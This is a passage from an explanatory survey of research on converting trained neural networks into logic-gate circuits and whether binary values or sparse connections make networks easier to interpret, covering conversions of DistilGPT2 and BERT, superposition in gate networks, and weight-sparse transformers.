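| Fully connected | 98.27% | 96.89% | 97.01% |
| Convolutional | 99.00% | 98.21% | 97.92% |

Most of the accuracy loss came from making the activations binary. Turning the neurons into logic made little difference, and raised accuracy slightly in one case. However, the first and last layers still used arithmetic, and the first layer of the fully connected network accounts for 79% of the original multiplications. Nazemi's team also trained their networks with conversion in mind, so they didn't test how conversion affects an ordinary network.

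Brudermueller, Shung and colleagues did so in *Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks* (2020), using two sets of medical records. They rounded each neuron's signals to a few bits and trained a random forest, a group of decision trees that vote, to predict the neuron's output from the layer below. Then they rewrote the forests as gates. For comparison, they also translated each network directly into adders and multipliers. The table gives the better of two levels of rounding:

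| Task | Hidden neurons | Network | Forests as gates | Direct translation | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal bleeding | 12 | 83.28% | 83.28% | 83.28% | 50% |
| Internal bleeding | 22 | 85.93% | 59.27% | 52.48% | 50% |
| HIV survival | 15 | 63.20% | 49.80% | 63.20% | 33.33% |
| HIV survival | 60 | 75.58% | 39.39% | 34.97% | 33.33% |

(The paper's text gives 59.27% as a result for the HIV data, but its results table lists it under bleeding.)

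The forests kept the full accuracy of only the smallest network, which has 12 hidden neurons, and needed 50,684 gates to do so. For the largest network, they needed about 2.1 million gates and did little better than guessing. The direct translation of that network also failed, even with 32-bit numbers, which should be precise enough to reproduce it. Some of the loss may therefore come from a fault in the translation, such as numeric overflow, rather than from a limit of logic.

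### Turning attention into tables and rules

In a November 2026 paper, Li and colleagues converted two much larger networks, including their attention layers. The networks were DistilGPT2, a reduced version of the language model GPT-2 that has six blocks of layers, and the first six blocks of BERT. The team first trained each network to sort tweets into four emotions, using the TweetEval-emotion dataset.

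These networks represent each token (a word or part of a word) as hundreds of continuous numbers, which every block updates. In each block, twelve attention heads compare the token's "query" with the "keys" of other tokens and bring in information mainly from the best matches. Earlier conversions could build fixed weights into their tables, but attention multiplies activations by other activations, and both change with the input.

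The circuit handles a tweet like this:

1. A table gives each token one of 64 states, which replaces its continuous numbers, and one of 256 fixed codes, which groups similar word pieces. The token from which the network reads its answer has 16 states of its own.
2. Each attention head shortens the query to one of 16 codes and the key to a pair of such codes. Small integer tables give a score for each combination of codes and for the distance between the tokens.
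3. The head selects every token whose score is within three of the highest.
4. The circuit records simple facts about the selected tokens, such as "head 0 selected at least one token in state 12".
5. Rules use these facts to give each token its next state. Each rule joins at most six conditions with AND.
6. After the last block, every fact that holds for the answer token adds integer votes for or against each emotion, and the highest total wins.

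Li's team call step 3 "order selection". They also tried "rule selection", in which a learned rule accepts or rejects each token separately, without comparing scores.

As in NullaNet, the rules only have to fit the patterns that occur in the training data. They may also be wrong in some of those cases, because matching the network exactly would take far more rules. For the tweets, the program kept a rule if it was right in at least 70% or 80% of the cases it covered, depending on the version.

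The program converts the network one block at a time, starting with the last, where it chooses states that help separate the four emotions. In each earlier block, it chooses states that preserve the distinctions the next block uses, and it can discard any others. While fitting a block, it takes the input states from the original network, so mistakes in other blocks don't affect the fit. At the end, it refits all the rules on the states that the complete circuit produces.

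Li and colleagues prove that the circuit's error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of its blocks and its final vote. A block errs when it receives the right states but passes on a wrong one that the next block can distinguish from the right one. The bound rules out runaway growth of errors, but six modest error rates can still add up to a large one.

### How much of the advantage survives

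The circuit made from DistilGPT2 classifies 67.7% of the test tweets correctly, compared with 74.7% for the network. That looks like a small loss until one considers how far a very simple method gets. A bag of words ignores word order and adds up a weight for each word piece in the tweet. Li's team fitted one for each network, on the same tweets as the circuit:

| Test accuracy | DistilGPT2 | BERT, six blocks |
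|---|---|---|
| Original network | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| Circuit, order selection | 67.7% | 71.1% |
| Circuit, rule selection | 56.4% | 61.8% |
| Bag of words | 64.0% | 63.8% |

What matters is how much of the network's lead over the bag of words the circuit keeps:

surviving share = (circuit − bag of words) / (network − bag of words)

The DistilGPT2 circuit keeps 3.7 of the 10.7 points of accuracy that the network gains over word counting, or about 35%. The BERT circuit keeps 7.3 of 16.2 points, or about 45%. Conversion therefore loses more than half of each network's gain. These shares are rough, because a one-point change in a circuit's accuracy moves the share by nine percentage points for DistilGPT2 and six for BERT. Over five runs of the conversion, the accuracies had standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.1 points.

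The tweets are also a favorable case. The team tested four tasks from the standard GLUE collection, which involve judging sentiment, grammar, and whether two sentences or two questions mean the same thing. The same calculation on the average accuracies gives a surviving share of about 18% for DistilGPT2 and 20% for BERT. On one task, the DistilGPT2 circuit did worse than the bag of words.

With rule selection, which makes every step before the vote a rule, both tweet circuits do worse than the bag of words. This is probably because how much an attention head takes from one token depends on how well the others match, and a rule that judges each token separately can't account for that. Rule selection did slightly better than order selection on the grammar task, but the version that did well on tweets still compares numerical scores in its attention step.

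BiBERT, a binarized BERT that keeps some arithmetic, reached 73.9% on the tweets, or 62% of the advantage. The comparison is imperfect because BiBERT retrains the whole network, but it suggests that much of the loss comes from reducing the signals to few bits, as in NullaNet, and less from replacing the remaining arithmetic with rules.

Because the conversion starts at the top, Li's team could stop after any block and leave the rest of the network as it was. These are their results for DistilGPT2 on the tweets:

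| Blocks converted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.7% | 75.9% | 74.5% | 73.1% | 71.7% | 69.1% | 67.7% |
| Agreement with the network | 100% | 89.9% | 86.1% | 82.3% | 78.6% | 74.6% | 71.1% |

No single block causes the loss. Converting the top block changed about one answer in ten but raised accuracy slightly, so accuracy alone would not show that anything had been lost.

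### Whether the circuit explains the network or replaces it

The circuit explains its own decisions exactly. One test tweet reads "So exhausted I could cry", followed by a crying emoji, and the circuit made from DistilGPT2 classifies it as sadness, 495 votes ahead of joy. Of the 61 facts that hold, three favor sadness most strongly and together supply 263 votes of the lead:

- Head 0 selected a token with the code for "exhausted", which also covers "feel", "feeling" and "alone".
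- It selected a token with the code for "cry", which also covers "bad" and "lack".
- It selected a token in a state that the circuit gives to "exhausted" here and to "heart", "miss" and "lost" elsewhere.

This account is sensible, but it is close to what a bag-of-words model would give. Head 0 selected every token in this short tweet, so attention did not single out the important ones. The codes and states are also unnamed, so an analyst has to guess what "cry", "bad" and "lack" have in common.

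Parts of the circuit are harder to read. In the DistilGPT2 version, the rules that change token states contain only 1,436 literals, but the tables for codes and attention scores contain another 226,665. Another table, of 47 million bits, gives each word piece its initial state and code at every position.

The circuits are much weaker as explanations of the original networks. They disagree with DistilGPT2 on 29% of the test tweets and with BERT on 25%, and in those cases their logic can't explain the network's output. The bag-of-words models disagree on 35% and 31%, so the circuits reduce the disagreement by only about a sixth to a fifth.

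Some of the disagreement between the circuits and the network is deliberate. Li and colleagues fitted the circuits only on tweets that the network had classified correctly, so that the circuits wouldn't copy its mistakes. In one run with DistilGPT2, this raised accuracy from 66.4% to 68.3% but lowered agreement with the network from 72.0% to 71.0%. The change helps someone who wants a replacement that needs fewer resources, but it makes the circuits less useful for studying why the network fails.

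The best evidence that the circuits capture something about the networks comes from 2,000 tweets collected for other tasks:

| Agreement with the network | DistilGPT2, test tweets | DistilGPT2, other tweets | BERT, test tweets | BERT, other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit, order selection | 71.0% | 62.3% | 75.2% | 62.7% |
| Bag of words | 65.3% | 42.8% | 68.7% | 47.3% |

On unfamiliar tweets, the circuits' lead in matching the network grows from about six points to between 15 and 20. If the circuits were just another way to label the training tweets, there would be little reason to expect them to match the network so much better on unfamiliar ones. Even so, they disagree with the network on more than a third of the unfamiliar tweets.

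Simplified models are known to have trouble with unfamiliar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small attention networks to match brackets. They simplified the queries and keys, for instance by replacing each with the nearest of a few typical values, much as Li's codes do. Another version, which kept only four dimensions of the queries and keys, made nearly the same predictions as the network on familiar bracket patterns but often differed on new ones, which the network handled almost perfectly. A third version let each token attend to only one other. On brackets nested more deeply than in training, it was slightly more accurate than the network and so made the network look better than it was.

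Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in networks that complete computer code. The gaps were larger where a prediction depends on using one feature precisely and smaller where many local clues contribute. Recognizing emotion in tweets probably relies on many such clues, so Li's method might do worse on tasks that need exact reasoning. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, concludes more generally that an interpretation should predict when a model will fail and which interventions would change its behavior.

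In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard for an explanation. They rewrite a small trained network as a program in RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of an attention network. This rewrite is exact if one normalization step is close enough to linear. They then remove every part of the program they can without changing its behavior much. They call the result faithful only if, on at least 90% of inputs, it matches the network at every position where training scored a prediction.

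Averaged over all five tasks, Li's circuits exceed 90% agreement when only the top block is converted. The complete circuits reach 73.7% for DistilGPT2 and 76.1% for BERT.

The two projects studied very different networks. Huang and colleagues used small ones trained on tasks with known algorithms, such as copying a sequence or finding its most common symbol. They often recovered short programs from networks that also worked on inputs longer than those they were trained on, but failed on networks that didn't. A network may therefore need to have learned something simple before anyone can extract a short, faithful description of it. It is unclear whether a network that recognizes emotions has learned anything that simple.

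### Five gates on top of a sparse autoencoder

Another approach leaves the network unchanged and converts only a small classifier that reads its activations. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) does this with Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer language model. A sparse autoencoder turns the activations into features, and a threshold turns each feature into a bit. A program then searches for a rule of at most five gates that answers a yes-or-no question about the text, such as whether it is spam.

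Over 24 tasks, the rules averaged 3.5 gates and 80.49% accuracy. A classifier with access to all 16,384 features of one autoencoder reached 81.66%. That gap is within the experiment's uncertainty, but the comparison favors the rules because they could use every layer and token, while the classifier had only the last token at layer 20. When restricted to the same layer and token, the rules were 7.64 points less accurate than the classifier.

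At that layer and token, the loss can be followed step by step:

| What the classifier uses | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Continuous activations | 83.76% |
| All autoencoder features, as continuous numbers | 81.66% |
| Up to 256 features as bits, in a circuit averaging 6,157 gates | 79.17% |
| A few features as bits, in at most five gates | 74.02% |

The largest drop comes from shortening the circuit. Converting to bits causes a drop less than half as large, and part of that may come from using fewer features. The 6,157-gate circuit exactly computes a weighted sum with rounded weights, so translating that sum into gates lost nothing.

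Spanioli and David also trained ordinary classifiers on the same features that each five-gate rule had selected from all layers. These classifiers did no better than the rules, averaging between 80.39% and 80.61%. Once about four yes-or-no features have been chosen, logic can express nearly everything they contribute. The five-gate rules beat the full-feature classifier by 2.57 points on tasks that depend on what a text mentions, such as spam detection, but trailed it by 5.58 points on tasks that depend on relationships, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing.

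The rules are short because most of the computation happens in the autoencoder, whose encoder is continuous. Each feature is a weighted sum of 3,584 activations, so a rule with four features depends on more than 14,000 real-valued weights. A rule is also only as clear as its features' descriptions, which a language model wrote. One rule classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical with 80% accuracy, yet one of its features is described as financial results and scientific findings, and another as legal terms. Either the descriptions are wrong or the rule relies on a quirk of the data.

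## Whether continuous values are what makes networks hard to read

When researchers convert a trained network into logic, much of the loss seems to come from squeezing continuous signals into a few bits. One might hope that the same step also removes the main obstacle to reading a network. The argument goes like this:

1. A continuous activation can help represent several features at once, which is superposition.
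2. Superposition is the reason that single units are hard to interpret.
3. A wire in a gate network carries only one bit.
4. One bit leaves no room for superposition, so the gates should be readable.

It is true that each wire carries one bit, but the rest of the argument is weaker than it looks.

### Six features on four wires

Suppose that a circuit has to pass on six features, A to F, over four wires. Four wires form six different pairs, so each feature can switch on its own pair:

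| Active feature | Wire 1 | Wire 2 | Wire 3 | Wire 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each wire is the OR of three features. Wire 1, for example, is A OR B OR C. To read a feature, the circuit takes the AND of the two wires that include it. The circuit uses eight OR gates and six AND gates in total.

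If only B is active, wires 1 and 3 are on. The AND for B gives 1, and every other AND gives 0 because at least one of its wires is off. The circuit reads all six features correctly when at most one is active, even though no wire stands for a single feature.

When two features are active at once, the circuit also reads inactive features as active. A and B together switch on wires 1, 2 and 3, so the circuit also reads D as active. A and F switch on all four wires, so it reads all six features as active. Of the 15 possible pairs, 12 cause one false reading and three cause four. No other way of reading the wires could fix this for every pair, because four wires have only 16 patterns and there are 22 ways for at most two of six features to be active.

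Wider layers can represent more active features at once. Take 1,000 wires and a million features, each of which switches on 20 wires chosen at random, so that each wire is used by about 20,000 features. If five features are active, at most 100 wires are on. The circuit misreads an inactive feature only if all 20 of its wires are among those 100, which has a chance of at most one in 10²⁰. This is essentially a Bloom filter, a standard way to store a set compactly. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) mentions Bloom filters as one way to represent features.

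Continuous values do add capacity. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a simple limit. If m units take values between −R and R, and two values must differ by at least δ to be distinguishable, the number of distinguishable patterns is at most

(1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ

A group of m units restricted to −1 and +1 can take 2ᵐ distinct states. If each unit has 256 levels, the group can take 2⁸ᵐ, so one such unit can hold as much information as eight binary wires. A binary network therefore needs more units to hold the same information, but it can share them among features in the same way.

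The survey by Shi and colleagues also describes a trained network that learned a code much like the one in the table. The network used 50 continuous units to compute a simple function of 100 features. Each feature used five to seven units, and each unit served 10 to 12 features. The network learned this code when training penalized large errors especially heavily. With the usual squared error, it handled half the features and dropped the rest.

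### Mixed units without superposition

A unit can also be hard to read when there is no superposition at all. Here three features share three wires:

```
w1 = XOR(A, B)
w2 = XOR(B, C)
w3 = XOR(w1, C)
```

Every wire depends on at least two features, but the features don't interfere with each other. Whichever features are active, A is `w2` XOR `w3`, C is `w1` XOR `w3`, and B is the XOR of all three wires. An analyst who examined one wire at a time would still find no clear meaning. Shi and colleagues make the same point about continuous networks, where rotating a clean set of feature directions makes each unit respond to several features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that mixed units are not in themselves evidence of superposition.

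Training can produce such mixtures even when a network has more neurons than features. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found features sharing neurons in small networks of this kind. They suggest that overlapping codes far outnumber non-overlapping ones, so training is more likely to find an overlapping code and get stuck there. If they are right, the same could happen in gate networks.

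Continuous units may be easier to read than the argument assumes. Cammarata's results on image models suggest this, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that individual neurons in language models describe the computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

Even if each unit in a network had a clear meaning, the connections between units would still need explaining. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on interpretability, describes "interference weights", which arise because features have to pass through a channel with fewer dimensions than there are features. As a result, a large weight can link two features that never interact on real data. Even with perfect labels for the features, an analyst who saw only the weights would infer a connection that plays no useful role.

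### Computing with shared units

Passing features along is easier than computing with them, but *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that shared units can do both. Its basic task is to compute the AND of every pair of features. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs, and the obvious design uses one unit for each.

Their design needs far fewer units as the number of features grows. Each unit reads a random subset of the features and computes

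output = ReLU(number of active features in the subset − 1)

so it stays at 0 until at least two of them are active. To read "A AND B", a later step averages all the units whose subsets contain both A and B. If both features are active, each of those units outputs at least 1. Otherwise, a unit can respond only because of other active features. When few features are active, this is rare enough that the average stays close to 0.

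If the features start out on separate wires, the number of units grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. Shi and colleagues put that eighth power at about 25 billion for a million features. The result shows what is possible for very large networks, but it is no guide to practical sizes.

This design does not depend on continuous values. A binarized neuron with a threshold of two could replace each unit, if it can have zero weights. It would output 1 when both features are active, and never more than the original unit otherwise. Another binarized neuron could read the result by checking whether most of the relevant units are on. A binarized network can therefore compute in superposition as well as store features in it.

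Hänni and colleagues extend the idea to deep networks by adding layers that clean up small errors before they accumulate. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network of width d can then imitate a Boolean circuit of width d^1.5, as long as only a few of the circuit's wires are on at once. For example, layers of 10,000 units could imitate layers of a million gates. The published argument is a proof sketch. If trained networks worked like this, an analyst would have to work out a gate circuit much larger than the network.

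It is unclear whether continuous values are what makes networks hard to read. The theory covers only features that are either on or off and rarely on, and real features may not fit this description. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a toy network trained on the all-pairs task developed dense circuits, unlike the sparse ones in the proofs. The theory also includes a proof that a wide enough network with random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable, so finding a feature in a network is weak evidence that the network uses it.

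Adler and Shavit study how much sharing can save. Suppose that one network design must be able to compute any list of 1,000 pairwise ANDs of 1,000 features, depending on how its parameters are set. There are about 499,500¹⁰⁰⁰ such lists, and each requires different parameter settings, so the parameters need at least

1,000 × log₂ 499,500 ≈ 18,900 bits

This argument assumes nothing about the activations, so it applies to binary networks too, but it constrains dense networks and gate networks very differently. A dense layer of n units has n² weights, so with one bit per weight, the limit alone would allow a single layer of 138 units, although Adler and Shavit's construction is larger. A gate needs four bits to specify its type and about 21 for its two input wires, so a gate network needs at least about 740 gates. The obvious design, with one AND gate for each output, needs 1,000.

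Sharing could thus save a dense network most of its units but a gate network at most about a quarter of its gates. That limit applies to a design that must handle every list, and a particular function may need far fewer gates. Reading shared features also takes more components in a gate network. One dense neuron can read a feature spread over 20 wires, while a gate network needs 19 two-input AND gates. Dense connections therefore seem to matter more than continuous values in making superposition worthwhile. No published study appears to have looked for superposition in trained logic gate networks.

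### An ordinary network as a gate circuit

The size of a multiplier gives a rough idea of how many gates an exact circuit for an ordinary network would need. To multiply two eight-bit numbers, 64 AND gates combine every bit of one number with every bit of the other. This gives eight rows, and seven additions combine them, as in long multiplication. Adding two n-bit numbers takes 5n − 3 gates if XOR counts as a single gate, according to *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025), or 37 gates for eight bits. The total is

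64 + 7 × 37 = 323 gates

A small digit classifier with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and ten outputs has 79,400 weights. Giving each weight its own multiplier takes about 26 million gates, not including those that add up the products. Since the weights are fixed after training, a design tool can remove the rows of each multiplier that correspond to 0 bits in the weight. That typically leaves four rows and three additions, or about 110 gates per weight, which is still nearly nine million in total. A real chip computes the same function by reusing a smaller set of multipliers.

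Every wire in this netlist carries one bit, but a good chip analyst would group the wires into numbers, recognize the arithmetic and recover the 79,400 weights, a numerical description that is shorter than the netlist in this case.

The 8,000-gate digit circuit by Fojcik's team is about a thousand times smaller, not counting the class vote in one network and the addition of products in the other. Both circuits are entirely binary, so this difference must come from their size and structure.

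### Separating binary values from sparse connections

Logic gate networks differ from ordinary networks in two ways at once: their values are binary and their connections are sparse. A fair test would vary these separately, which gives four cases:

| | Continuous values | Binary values |
|---|---|---|
| Dense connections | Ordinary networks: approximate explanations with an error term | Binarized networks: exact answers, but no known gain in meaning |
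| Sparse connections | Weight-sparse transformers: small, partly readable circuits for simple tasks | Logic gate networks: exact answers, but clear meanings mostly in small circuits with named inputs |

The most direct test of binary values alone applies them to the tool that analyzes the network, without changing the network itself. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) forced the features of sparse autoencoders, and of similar models called transcoders, to be either 0 or 1. They were concerned that features often have a clear meaning only when strongly active. For example, one feature of a small language model was strongly active on documentation in Python code but weakly active on all sorts of text.

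The team had a language model describe each feature and then tested how well the description predicted where the feature was active. Binary features scored at least as well as continuous ones. But when the team weighted the scores by how often each feature was active, the binary features often did slightly worse. Some binary features were active almost all the time, in one case on more than half of all tokens, and had no clear meaning. No continuous feature in the same comparison was active on more than 10% of tokens.

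Quirke and colleagues suspect that these features absorbed the unclear information that weak activations used to carry. The binary versions also reproduced the network's activity less accurately. The method in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) may avoid some of these problems. It uses a different training objective, and the paper reports no significant extra loss and no such constantly active features.

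Sparse connections have had a larger effect. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. The remaining weights and the activations were continuous, although the team also set three-quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the network.

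They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it with everything else held at its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the point where the string has to close.

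Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. It detects opening brackets and averages the detector's values over all the text so far, so a larger average means deeper nesting. The team therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The prediction was correct, even for dense models of similar ability. Here a continuous value was part of a readable explanation, and the team used its size to make the prediction.

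Gao and colleagues also tried to make the circuits binary by restricting each node to two levels. This often worked, though the results were noisy. With the total number of weights held fixed, allowing more nonzero weights generally made the circuits easier to binarize but larger. This suggests that binary values and sparse connections are different kinds of simplicity.

The circuits are not fully readable, because in harder tasks some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things. A small circuit found by pruning may also show how a model could do a task without showing how the full model does it. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main results but found that pruning could also produce a circuit that did well on a nonsense task. Some nodes had different roles in the pruned model, and some important attention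 patterns were missing.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) try to explain single weights across all the training text instead of within one task. They conclude that the weights appear interpretable, which supports the case for sparsity without relying on pruned circuits.

This evidence suggests that dense connections are a greater obstacle than continuous values, but it is not a controlled comparison. No published study appears to have tested all four kinds of network on one task, at the same accuracy and with the same measure of readability. Nobody seems even to have compared circuit sizes in binarized and ordinary networks of equal accuracy, or compared a logic gate network with a continuous network whose units also have two inputs each. Handwritten digits would be a good first task, because all four kinds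 should be able to reach similar accuracy on them. Such a test would still not address the missing labels, a problem that all four kinds share.

### What sparse training costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, in training and in use. This is partly because GPUs are fastest when they multiply whole blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The training method also calculates updates for all the weights, including those it then sets to zero.

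The team expect better software to narrow the gap but not to close it. They also had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Gao describes sparse weights in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* as a straightforward way to rule out interference weights, but with a "terrible cost".

One way to avoid the extra computation is to study an existing dense model. Gao's team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan,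 Huang and colleagues (2026) aim to extract circuits from dense models without the computation needed to train a sparse one.

### The plan for a language model made of gates

The idea of making a language model both sparse and binary predates most of this work. *Sparse trinary weighted RNNs as a path to better language model interpretability* (2022), a forum post, argues that transformers are hard to read because they have continuous weights, dense connections and no clear state that changes from one token to the next. It proposes a recurrent network, which has such a state, with binary activations and weights of −1, 0 or +1, most of them 0.

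Adders and comparators could then replace the arithmetic, and design tools could simplify the result. The model would become a finite state machine, a circuit that reads a token, updates a fixed set of bits and repeats. The author hoped that SAT solvers could answer questions about it, and that a sparse enough model would separate into mostly independent modules. The author based the hope for modules only on a "vague intuition", and the learned circuits studied since then provide little evidence for it.

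A commenter objected that a network with coarser values would need many more neurons and be no easier to read. On superposition, the author pointed out that n bits can hold more than n features if few are active, and the commenter replied that coarser values make it harder to do this without interference. The four-wire example supports both points. Another commenter guessed that the network might need 10,000 times as many weights, but thought this could be an advantage if each weight did fewer things.

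Parts of the plan have since proved feasible. *Hadamrnn* presents a way to train recurrent networks with binary or sparse ternary recurrent weights, which it describes as a previously open problem. The 2022 post's author later reported building a fairly small language model that reads text one byte at a time and is made entirely of AND gates and inverters. The tools for simplifying and analyzing it were still being built at that point, so it was not yet known whether the gates made the model easier to understand.

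The main objection is still the amount of computation that training takes. Weak pressure toward sparsity leaves the network almost as tangled as before, and pressure strong enough to help makes it either much less capable or far more computationally demanding to train. One of the researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers has since called the estimate of 100 to 1,000 times as much computation "quite pessimistic", because the team had made little effort to be efficient. The researcher also argues that a readable model would be very valuable for science even if it needed 100 times as much computation as the best ordinary models.
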